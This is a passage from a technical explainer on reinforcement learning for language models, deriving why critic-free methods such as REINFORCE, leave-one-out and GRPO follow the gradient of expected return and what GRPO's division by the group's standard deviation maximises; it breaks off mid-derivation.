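# Why policy-gradient methods without a critic still maximise expected return

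## What is a critic, and what is left when it is removed?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer gives the result a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to do more of what received a high reward. AI developers use it on language models that have already been trained on text, for instance to make them better at mathematics or programming. The older method for language models also trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come, but many current methods have no critic.

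Take a language model answering a maths question. It writes a solution one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), a program compares the final result with the known answer, and the solution earns 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token, and therefore to each whole solution. Its symbol is π, and θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The *state* is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the *action* is the next token. The *return* is the total reward of one episode, here simply the score R of one solution. The *expected return* is the average of that score over the training questions and over everything the policy might write in reply:

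J(θ) = E[R]

A model that solves a given question in 30% of its attempts has an expected return of 0.3 on that question.

The *policy gradient*, ∇J(θ), is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises expected return fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly, since the model could write far too many different solutions, so training estimates it from samples. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the policy-gradient methods one common shape:

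change in θ ∝ weight × ∇ log π(action | state)

The second factor, the *score*, is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely. The weight is a single number that measures how good the outcome was. A positive weight makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the simplest version, the weight is R itself, so a correct solution makes its tokens more likely and a wrong one leaves the parameters unchanged.

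The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return if the current policy continues from there. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, given at the end, V is the probability that the solution will be correct given the text so far, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking the Critic*. Suppose the model writes a four-step solution that ends correctly. Its chance of success is 0.3 before it writes anything, 0.6 after a good first step, 0.5 after a clumsy second one and 0.9 after the third. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same state, so the first step has an advantage of +0.3 and the second has an advantage of −0.1.

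A *critic* is a network trained to predict those chances, which exist with or without it. In language-model training, the critic is typically a copy of the model that outputs one number at each token (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *Le Critique*). Expected return is the average of the true V over the starting questions, so it depends on the policy, the questions and the reward, but not on any estimate of V.

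The critic is separate from the reward, although both assign a number to a piece of text. Where no program can check answers, developers often train a reward model to score them once they are finished. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two models by whether they change during training: the reward model stays fixed, which keeps the objective fixed, while the critic keeps learning because it predicts the returns of a changing policy. Removing the critic does not change how finished answers are scored.

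### Four jobs for a value function

How much a system loses when its value function is removed depends on what the value function was used for. Venkatraman and colleagues mention four uses, and in two of them the value function helps determine what the system does.

In Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari-playing system DQN, the network estimates the return that would follow each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. There is no separate policy, so removing the value network leaves no way to choose a move. DeepMind's board-game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero do have a policy network, but they choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and a value network helps guide that search by evaluating the positions it reaches. Without those evaluations, the policy network could still be used to propose moves, but the programs would lose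 the rule they use to select them.

The other two uses of a critic are in training. One is *bootstrapping*, which uses the critic's prediction in place of rewards that have not yet arrived. The other is as a *baseline*, a number that the update subtracts from the return to reduce noise. For example, if the model nearly always gets a question right and its expected return is 0.9, the update weights a correct solution with a return of 1 by only 0.1. A baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged.

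Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard policy-gradient method with a critic, mixes the two jobs, and a setting called λ controls the mixture. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, write out the arithmetic for a language model. At each step t the method first computes the surprise

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that step (zero until the end), V is now the critic's prediction, and the value after the last step counts as zero. It then adds up the surprises from that step onwards, discounting later ones by powers of λ:

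Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

If the critic predicts the four chances above correctly, the surprises are 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the first step gets their sum, 0.7, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting prediction of 0.3. The intermediate predictions cancel, so the critic serves only as a baseline. With λ = 0, the first step gets 0.3, which is the difference between two predictions and doesn't include the reward the solution earned. Values of λ between 0 and 1 rely partly on the critic.

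Both jobs end with training, after which, as Qi and colleagues point out, developers discard the critic. Because the deployed model never uses the critic, Qi and colleagues can show the critic the reference answer during training. The finished model answers questions by sampling tokens from π, as it would if it had been trained without a critic.

At least one design has a fifth use for the critic, though still only during training. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues train a critic in an ordinary PPO run, freeze it, and then continue training the policy with the critic's score for each solution as the only reward. They correct the score for a bias against long answers and round it to 1 or 0. Removing this critic would remove the objective. The effect of removing a critic therefore depends on how the network is used, and the name "critic" gives little indication of that.

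### What each method keeps

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the update described above. It samples, scores, and weights by the return, usually after subtracting a baseline. The leave-one-out version (RLOO) samples several solutions to the same question and uses the mean reward of the *other* solutions as each one's baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also compares solutions within a group, but it subtracts the whole group's mean reward and then divides by the standard deviation.

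If the model writes four solutions and only one is right, with a reward of 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, leave-one-out gives the right solution a weight of 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 instead gives weights of 0.75 and −0.25, which are three quarters of the leave-one-out weights. The two methods therefore differ only by a constant factor until the weights are also divided by the standard deviation.

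Evolution strategies add random noise to the parameters θ many times, score each perturbed copy of the model, and move θ towards the perturbations that scored well, so they do not need ∇ log π.

| Method | Reward | Objective it sets out to raise | Baseline | Learned value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Score of the answer | J(θ) | Optional, e.g. a running average of rewards | No |
| Leave-one-out | Score of the answer | J(θ) | Mean reward of the other answers to the question | No |
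| GRPO | Score of the answer | J(θ), through a clipped substitute | Mean reward of the group, then division by the spread | No |
| Evolution strategies | Score of the answers from each perturbed model | Expected return averaged over perturbations of θ | Optional, e.g. the mean score of the perturbed copies | No |
| PPO | Score of the answer | J(θ), through a clipped substitute | Critic's prediction at each token | Yes |

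In PPO and GRPO, "clipped" means that changing a token's probability in the direction indicated by its weight stops improving the objective once the change exceeds a set ratio. Some versions of these methods also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, whether or not they use a critic.

The last column has only one yes, and Lambert reports the same for the policy-gradient methods he compares. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives step-by-step protocols for PPO, REINFORCE, leave-one-out and GRPO, and only PPO's includes the line "update the value function". It presents all four as solutions to the same problem, which is to raise expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

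Critic-free methods assign one weight to the whole solution and apply it to every token, so the clumsy second step in the example is reinforced as much as the good first one. Over many samples this error averages out, because clumsy steps appear more often in solutions that fail. PPO can in principle weight the steps differently within a single solution, if its critic is accurate.

### Why language-model training dropped the critic

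Early training from human feedback mostly used PPO, which has a critic. DeepSeek then trained a strong reasoning model with GRPO, which has no critic, and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the open-source community largely stopped using critics after that, to save memory, simplify training and avoid unreliable value estimates.

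The most obvious benefit of removing the critic is that it saves memory. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and unlike a reward model it is still being trained, so the hardware must also store its gradients and optimiser data. PPO with a reward model can involve four large networks: the policy, a frozen copy of it for the drift penalty, the reward model and the critic. In the maths example, a small program replaces the reward model, and many developers now also leave out the drift penalty, so they don't need the frozen copy. Only the policy and the critic then remain, so dropping the critic halves the number of networks.

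In exchange for this saving, a group baseline requires several sampled answers to each question. *DeepSeekMath* reports using 64. Venkatraman and colleagues add that training has to wait for the slowest answer in each group, which becomes a bigger problem as answers get longer.

Unreliable estimates are the more interesting complaint, and much of it comes back to there being one reward at the end. The critic has to make a prediction at every token, but the only evidence it gets from a solution is the final 1 or 0, which serves as the target at every position. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show what this does to the critic's squared error. For one solution of T tokens, with predictions vₜ and mean prediction v̄,

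(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the solution, so the critic is penalised for every rise and fall. In the four-step example, where the predictions 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 are exactly right and R = 1, the error is 0.2275, and about 0.047 of that comes from tracking the true chances as they changed. In the experiments, the true chances were estimated by having the model finish the same partial solution many times. They often jumped sharply from one step to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat.

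The target itself is sound, because when final scores are averaged over enough solutions that pass through the same partial text, the best prediction is still the true V. But in a long solution almost every partial text occurs only once, so the critic has to generalise from other texts, and a tendency towards flat predictions can then make its estimates less accurate.

Long reasoning makes the prediction harder still. A model that reflects and backtracks may contradict what it wrote earlier, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason why a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward. *VinePPO* (2024) tested value networks on reasoning tasks and found that they barely beat a random baseline at comparing alternative next steps. There may also be a theoretical limit. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) cites a construction in which computing the value function is P-complete, which puts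 it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Such problems probably need many sequential steps, and a critic that produces its estimate in a single pass has a fixed number of them. Ordinary maths questions may not be close to this worst case.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues froze a critic and measured how often it ranked a solution that would succeed above one that would fail, where 0.5 is chance. After only 256 tokens, it scored 0.958 across all questions, largely because it could distinguish hard questions from easy ones. Among attempts at the *same* question, it started near chance and reached 0.84 after 4,096 tokens. A group mean also measures how hard a question is, without a second network, so this critic added little beyond the group mean early in an answer.

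Developers dropped the critic because it required a lot of compute and was often poor at reducing noise, not because they objected to maximising reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that well-tuned PPO performs comparably to GRPO, but favours GRPO because it needs less compute and tuning.

### Objective or estimate?

A training method without a value function can still maximise an objective, and which one depends on the average of ĝ, the update direction it computes from one batch of samples. If that average is ∇J(θ), or a positive multiple of it, the method performs gradient ascent on expected return, however noisy the individual steps are. If the average is the gradient of some other function, the method maximises that function instead. The question is therefore whether removing the critic changes the average of ĝ or only its variance.

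Venkatraman and colleagues say that value functions affect only how the advantages are computed, not the structure of the policy gradient. Wei and colleagues likewise treat PPO and GRPO as two estimators of the same gradient, and measure how closely each matches its direction. This view is right about the critic, but a working method has other parts, and GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, the clipping and the drift penalty each need checking separately. The critic needs checking too, because its errors enter the update directly when λ is below 1. Qi and colleagues note that the estimate is then biased unless the critic is exactly right in every state the policy visits. When it is biased, removing the critic can bring a method closer to the gradient of expected return.

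## Does REINFORCE without a critic follow the gradient of expected return?

REINFORCE without a critic follows the gradient of expected return on average. Williams (1992) proved this in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* for networks that produce random outputs and receive a single number as their reward. The proof doesn't use a prediction of future reward. Critics already existed, and Williams mentions them as a common addition for tasks with delayed rewards, but REINFORCE did not originally include one.

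The paper also states that the goal is to find the parameters θ that maximise the expected reward, written here as J(θ).

### From expected return to an update

Take a single question, and let y stand for a whole answer. Written as a sum over all possible answers, the expected return is

J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y)

Changing θ changes the probabilities but not the rewards, because a given answer earns the same reward whichever parameters produced it. The gradient is therefore

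∇J(θ) = Σ ∇π(y) R(y)

This sum runs over every answer the model could write, and it isn't yet an average that sampling can estimate, because the terms are not multiplied by π(y). A rule from calculus fixes that. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), and substituting this gives

∇J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[R ∇ log π(y)]

The right-hand side is an average over answers sampled from the policy. We can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling an answer y and multiplying its reward by its score, ∇ log π(y). This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value equals the gradient.

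The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score of the answer is the sum of the scores of its tokens:

∇ log π(y) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

This is why critic-free methods multiply every token's score by the same reward. If the model also uses tools, such as a search engine, the probability of an episode includes the probability of each result the tools return. Lambert shows that these factors drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ, so the method doesn't need a model of how the search engine behaves.

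Williams also proved a version for episodes with many steps and one reward at the end. If all parameters share one learning rate, the average change in the parameters is exactly that learning rate times ∇J(θ). If they have different positive learning rates, the average change still points uphill wherever the gradient isn't zero, though no longer exactly along the gradient. The proof assumes that answers come from the current policy and that questions and rewards come from distributions that stay the same during training.

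### Why a baseline drops out

Most versions of REINFORCE weight the score by R − b instead of R, where b is the baseline. This adds a term −b ∇ log π(y) to the estimate, and the average of that term is zero:

E[b ∇ log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇π(y) / π(y) = b ∇ Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise them all. Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore changes the gradient computed from each sampled answer, but these changes average to zero over the policy's answers.

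The proof requires only that the baseline b not depend on the action whose score it multiplies, so b doesn't have to be a good prediction of anything. It may depend on the question, the text the model has already written, rewards from earlier batches, or other answers to the same question. The proof also works for each token separately, so b can differ at every token as long as what came before that token determines it.

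Here is the smallest example that shows the effect. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and training can change only one number, a logit z, which sets the success probability through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so J = p. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so the true gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The score is 1 − p = 0.8 after a correct answer and −p = −0.2 after a wrong one. Multiplying each score by R − b gives the following updates:

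| Baseline b | Update after a correct answer (20% of samples) | Update after a wrong answer (80% of samples) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 5 | −3.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 2.82 |

A baseline of 5 is unreasonably high, since no answer can earn more than 1. With this baseline, the update from every correct answer lowers the success probability, and the update from every wrong answer raises it. Wrong answers are four times as common as correct ones, so the increases outweigh the decreases and the mean gradient estimate is still 0.16. However, the estimates are much noisier, and training would need 49 times as many samples to average the noise down to the level obtained with a baseline of 0.2.

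The baseline of 0.8 in the table removes the noise completely, even though it is a bad prediction of the reward, which averages 0.2. This works only because the example has one parameter and two outcomes. No single number would do the same for a network with billions of parameters. But Williams makes the general point that the baseline with the least variance is usually not the mean reward, so even a perfect critic, which would predict the mean reward from every state exactly, usually wouldn't supply it. The least-variance baseline is also harder to estimate, and in early simulations by Peter Dayan it sped up learning only slightly.

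### Using the other answers as a baseline

The mean reward is still a convenient choice, and the leave-one-out baseline estimates it from the other answers to the same question. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used this baseline to train a network that proposes routes for the Travelling Salesman Problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Their slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020) credit the formula to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende. With G answers to a question, answer i gets the weight

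wᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ Rⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

The model samples the other answers independently, so their mean doesn't depend on answer i. The proof above applies, and the average update is exactly ∇J(θ).

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, including answer i. That baseline does depend on the answer it is applied to, so the proof no longer covers it. A line of algebra shows what happens instead. If R̄ is the mean of the whole group,

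Rᵢ − R̄ = (1 − 1/G) wᵢ

Each weight is a fixed fraction of the leave-one-out weight, so the average update is (1 − 1/G) ∇J(θ). The gradient keeps its direction but shrinks, by a quarter with four answers, as in the earlier example, and by less than 2% with 64. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, count this shrinkage among the biases of GRPO but add that a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't scale every question's gradient by the same factor, because the standard deviation differs from question to question.

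In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of PPO's components were unnecessary for training language models on human preferences. They compared PPO with simpler methods on Llama and Pythia models, using one dataset of dialogues and one of summaries. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers in direct comparisons. They report that the most basic policy-gradient algorithm beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%, and that leave-one-out also beat PPO with every model and dataset.

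Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ, a PPO setting that gives less noise and more bias at lower values. The reward the model reached in training was highest at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, and fell steadily as λ went down to 0, so in this setting the bias did more harm than the noise. They suggest this is because a pre-trained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes the estimates less noisy than they would be for a network that starts from random parameters.

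The experiments used small models and short answers, so they don't show that REINFORCE is better than PPO in general. On long tasks the noise grows, and a critic may be worth using.

### Biased weights and unbiased gradients

A critic-free weight often differs from the true advantage of an action, but the difference affects what the method maximises only if its product with the score has a nonzero average. Several people have argued that critic-free weights are wrong in some way, usually by finding such a difference and calling it a bias.

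A commenter on Turner's (2024) essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* wrote that "pure REINFORCE doesn't really maximize the sum of rewards", reasoning that other algorithms weight an action by an estimate of its effect on future reward, whereas REINFORCE uses the reward itself.

But the reward is an estimate of that effect. Write Q(s, a) for the average return when the policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. The reward of one sampled answer is a single draw from the distribution whose average is Q(s, a). In a task with one reward at the end, the average weight of an action is therefore

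E[R − b | s, a] = Q(s, a) − b = A(s, a) + (V(s) − b)

where A is the true advantage and V(s) is the value of the state. The bracket doesn't depend on the action, so it behaves like any other baseline and contributes nothing to the average update. What remains is the true advantage, which is the quantity the commenter says REINFORCE lacks.

In the four-step solution from the previous section, the chance of success was 0.6 before the clumsy second step and 0.5 after it. Suppose the model takes the clumsy step half the time and otherwise takes a better one, which leaves it with a chance of 0.7. If the baseline for the question is 0.3, the clumsy step gets an average weight of +0.2, although its advantage is −0.1, and the better step gets +0.4. The two probabilities have to add up to 1, so they can't both rise. On average, training makes the better step more likely and the clumsy one less likely,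 by the same amount as it would with the true advantages of +0.1 and −0.1.

The commenter describes the other algorithms as attempts to maximise reward "more consistently", and a less noisy gradient estimate does reduce the number of samples needed. But needing more samples doesn't give REINFORCE a different objective. Another participant in the same thread calls PPO a relatively small variation on REINFORCE, which fits the mathematics better.

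Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, make a more technical objection. They derive GRPO from REINFORCE, much as above, and agree that it is exact when the model writes one answer and gets one reward. They then consider tasks with several turns and a reward after each. GRPO, as they describe it, subtracts the group mean from the total reward of the episode and gives every turn the result. By turn h some of that reward has already arrived, and the group mean estimates the value of the starting state s₀ instead of the current state sₕ. Compared with the true advantage, the weight is off by

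(rewards before turn h) + V(sₕ) − V(s₀)

Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO is "inherently a single-turn method" with a bias that grows as the episode goes on. Their formula is correct, but it doesn't imply that the gradient is biased. All three terms are fixed before the model acts in turn h. They may be large and vary between episodes, but they don't depend on that action, so they drop out in expectation, just as the baseline of 5 did.

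In an example task with two turns, the model succeeds in the first turn half the time and in the second turn 20% of the time, regardless of the first result. Each success gives a reward of 1, so the value of the starting state is 0.7. The table gives the weights for the second turn, where the true advantages are +0.8 for a success and −0.2 for a failure.

| First turn | Error in the weights | Weight of a success in turn 2 | Weight of a failure in turn 2 | Mean update |
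|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.3 | 0.16 |
| Failure | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0.16 |

After a good first turn, even a failure in the second gets a positive weight. The mean update is 0.16 in both rows, the same as the true gradient in the one-logit example. The errors also cancel across the two rows, because the reward collected so far plus the reward still expected always averages to V(s₀). As an episode goes on, the spread of the error can grow, but its mean stays at zero. The spread raises the variance of the second-turn update to about 0.098 here, compared with 0.058 when the baseline is the correct value.

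Wan and colleagues prove the general result for agents that search the web over many turns. Their leave-one-out estimator uses the total reward of the episode and one baseline per question, with no value estimates for intermediate states, and on average it equals the gradient of expected return. They also used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model with up to ten turns per question. The model reached a higher reward than the same model trained with GRPO under otherwise identical settings. They attribute the gain to their method always learning from fresh samples, whereas their GRPO runs made several updates before sampling again.

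Mishra and colleagues also report that the gradient contributions from a group of answers spanned only about two effective directions, whether the group had 2, 4 or 8 answers. This is evidence about how much additional answers add to a single step, but it doesn't show that the average step points the wrong way. The larger groups did learn faster.

### Does the group mean shortchange hard questions?

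The title *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this directly. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the weights are zero and the group produces no update. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude such groups and analyse only *mixed* groups, in which some answers are correct and some are wrong.

Among mixed groups, the group mean is a biased estimate of the success probability. If the model solves a question 5% of the time and writes 8 answers, a mixed group has at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 12.5%. This overstates the success probability, so correct answers get less credit than their true advantage. For easy questions, the mean is too low, and wrong answers get too small a penalty. The proofs hold for any group size, and the error shrinks quickly as groups grow. For a question with a 20% success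 rate, it is 0.3 with 2 answers and about 0.04 with 8.

We can check whether this affects the gradient using the same one-logit question as before, with two answers per group. The third column gives the weight minus the true advantage. This difference is the same for both answers in a group.

| Result | Probability | Error in the weights | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.64 | +0.2 | 0 |
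| One correct | 0.32 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| Both correct | 0.04 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.08 |

In the mixed groups, the weights are too low by 0.3. Over all groups, the average error is zero, as Yang and colleagues state. The average update is 0.08, which is the true gradient of 0.16 multiplied by 1 − 1/G, or one half for a group of two. That factor is the same for hard and easy questions, so difficulty adds no further distortion.

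Some training code removes the uniform groups from the batch and draws new questions to replace them. This doesn't change the direction of the average update either. The removed groups would have contributed nothing, so replacing them multiplies the average update by the same positive number for every question. If the code instead kept sampling the same question until it got a mixed group, each question would have its own multiplier, largest for questions the model almost always or almost never solves, and training would no longer follow the gradient of J(θ).

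Yang and colleagues propose a correction that gives hard questions more weight and easy ones less, and they report better results on five mathematics benchmarks from adding it to GRPO and its variants. The improvement may well be real, but removing a bias in the gradient is a poor explanation for it. The correction changes what the method maximises, from the plain average over questions to one that favours hard questions. That can be a better target when the training budget is limited.

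### Where the ascent can end

Williams's theorem concerns the average direction of a step from the current parameters. It doesn't establish where training will finish, and Williams calls this a major limitation of the analysis.

Training can stop at a local optimum, where every small change in the parameters lowers the expected return even though a distant point would be better. In simulations that Williams describes, REINFORCE tended to converge to such points. Some of the more obvious reward functions had severe false maxima, so finding a solution often required choosing the reward carefully. Other gradient-ascent methods, including those with critics, have the same weakness.

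Noise can also determine the outcome before the average update has had much effect. Suppose there are two possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 2, and no baseline. Both rewards are positive, so whichever answer the model samples becomes more likely. If it draws the worse answer several times early on, it may stop trying the better one. Williams compares this to a random walk that drifts towards one of two barriers but always has some chance of ending at the other. One simple learning rule of this kind is known to always end up choosing a single action, with a small probability that it is the inferior one.

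A baseline between the two rewards prevents this, because the worse answer then gets a negative weight and the better one a positive weight. So a baseline can affect where training ends even though it doesn't change the average direction of any step. With rewards of 0 and 1, the leave-one-out baseline never gives a correct answer a negative weight or a wrong answer a positive one.

Finally, the update contains only the scores of answers that the model sampled. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts and writes 64 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is about 1 in 16,000. Almost every group contains only wrong answers, and the model learns nothing from it. In the one-logit example, the true gradient at that success rate is also about one in a million, so the expected return is nearly flat there and the missing signal isn't a defect of the estimate. A critic trained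 only on the same failed attempts would have no correct answer to learn from either.

Developers often deal with this by choosing which questions to train on. Wan and colleagues sampled 256 attempts at each training question. Their harder dataset kept only the questions that the model answered correctly between 2.5% and 10% of the time. An answer that the model never samples can still become more likely as a side effect, because all answers depend on the same parameters. But the reward it would have earned doesn't affect the update.

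## What does GRPO maximise when it divides by the spread of the group?

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO maximises an increasing function of each question's success rate, averaged over the questions. This is close to expected return but not the same. As shown in the previous section, subtracting the group's mean reward keeps the average update in the direction of the gradient of expected return. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the update's direction, because each question has its own divisor.

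In a group of G answers, answer i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (s + ε)

where R̄ is the mean reward of the group, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. In the earlier example with one correct answer out of four, subtracting the mean gave weights of 0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO's final weights are 1.73 and −0.58. With two correct answers out of four, s is 0.5 and the weights are 1 and −1.

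### From weights to an objective

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such weights maximise when rewards are 0 or 1. Let p be the chance that the policy answers a given question correctly. They consider objectives of the form

J_h(θ) = E[h(p)]

where the average runs over the training questions and h is an increasing function. By the chain rule, the gradient of this objective is the average of h′(p) ∇p. The factor ∇p is the gradient of expected return on one question, and the slope h′(p) is the weight that the question gets in the total. REINFORCE gives every question a weight of 1, so h(p) = p and the objective is plain expected return.

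We can find h for other methods in the same way. Suppose the weight of an answer depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the other answers in its group are correct. For a fixed number of other correct answers, the weight is b if the answer is right and a if it is wrong. Because the model samples the other answers independently, subtracting a from both weights as a baseline does not change the average update, which is therefore (b − a) ∇p. Averaging over the number of other correct answers gives ∇p multiplied by a function of p, which is h′, and integrating h′ gives h.

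### Where the arcsine comes from

For GRPO there is a shortcut. Leaving out ε, the update from one group equals

s × (average score of its correct answers − average score of its wrong answers)

where "score" again means ∇ log π. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this role of the standard deviation to compare several variants of GRPO. Without the division, the factor in front would be s² instead of s.

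However many answers in a mixed group are correct, the bracket averages ∇p / (p(1 − p)). Groups with identical rewards have s = 0 and contribute nothing. GRPO's average update for a question is therefore

(E[s] / (p(1 − p))) ∇p

In a very large group, s approaches √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single 0/1 reward. The weight of the question becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the function with this slope is

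h(p) = 2 arcsin √p

Differentiating it confirms this: 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

Without the division, E[s²] replaces E[s], and every question has the same weight, 1 − 1/G, as in the previous section. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives this weight.

Statisticians have long used the same arcsine function to analyse proportions. A success rate estimated from a fixed number of attempts is noisier around 50% than near 0% or 100%, and the arcsine scale makes the noise roughly equal everywhere. In GRPO, the function gives more weight to small gains on questions near either extreme. Raising one question's success rate from 1% to 2% adds as much to the large-group objective as raising another's from 50% to about 54%. In expected return, the first increase adds only as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

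This objective doesn't appear in the training code. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a short proof of the arcsine result and notes that the normalised weights average zero whatever the success rate. Their average therefore can't show whether the model is improving. The arcsine is the objective that the updates climb in the limit of infinitely large groups, and finite groups only estimate it.

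### Small groups stay closer to expected return

With small groups, the gradient estimate is noisy and also has a different average, so training maximises a different function. The table gives the weight of a question, E[s]/(p(1 − p)), for several group sizes. Under REINFORCE every entry would be 1. Only differences within a column matter, since scaling a whole column is equivalent to changing the learning rate.

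| Success rate p | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Large-group limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10 |

In the limit of large groups, a question with a 1% success rate gets five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. With groups of 8, it gets only 1.4 times the weight, because the standard deviation of a group with at least one correct and one wrong answer is always between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommending products, calls the division harmless for 0/1 rewards because the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 in groups of 8. For groups of size G, the weight of a question can't exceed √(G − 1).

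In GRPO, sampling more answers makes the estimate less noisy but also moves the objective further from expected return. Normally, sampling more reduces noise without changing the quantity being estimated.

In *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO's average update over mixed groups is the true gradient multiplied by a factor that grows without limit as the success rate approaches 0 or 1. For groups of 8 and a success rate of 1%, the factor is about 34. Only about 8% of groups are mixed at that success rate, and the rest produce no update, so averaging over all groups reduces the factor to 2.6. The individual updates aren't unusually large. The factor of 34 is high because the true gradient is tiny for such a question. It would apply to code that keeps sampling a question until it gets a mixed group.

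The constant ε has the opposite effect. Davis and Recht show that h gets closer to the straight line h(p) = p as ε increases. A value such as 0.00001 makes no noticeable difference in groups of 8, where s is at least 0.33. If ε were 10, every mixed group would have a divisor between 10.33 and 10.5, so GRPO would behave almost like the version without the division, but with a much lower learning rate.

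### When the two objectives disagree

Suppose a model is too small to do well on both of two questions. Some settings of its parameters give it a 10% success rate on each question, and others give it 0% on the first and 22% on the second. The uneven settings have the higher expected return, because their average success rate is 11% rather than 10%. The table adds each objective over the two questions.

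| Objective, added over both questions | 10% and 10% | 0% and 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| GRPO, large-group limit | 1.29 | 0.98 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With very large groups, GRPO's objective is clearly higher for the even split. With groups of 16 it is slightly higher, and with groups of 8 it ranks the two policies in the same order as expected return does. GRPO's objective and expected return can therefore rank policies differently, but at common group sizes this happens only when the two policies are fairly closely matched.

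The objectives can also have different maxima only if there are at least two questions. With one question, any change that raises p raises h(p), so all the objectives have the same maximum and their gradients differ only in length. If the policy can solve every question, a 100% success rate on all of them is best for any increasing h. Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which lead to comparable classifiers given enough data. They see no reason to prefer any h to the plain success rate, and say they don't know why the arcsine would be a good choice.

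That argument is about the best policy that exists, though, and a training run usually stops well short of it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives an example of how large the gap can be. Mroueh assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers, so questions never compete, and that each round of training finds the best policy for the current weights, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. Without clipping, and leaving out the small constant again, the success rate on a question then follows

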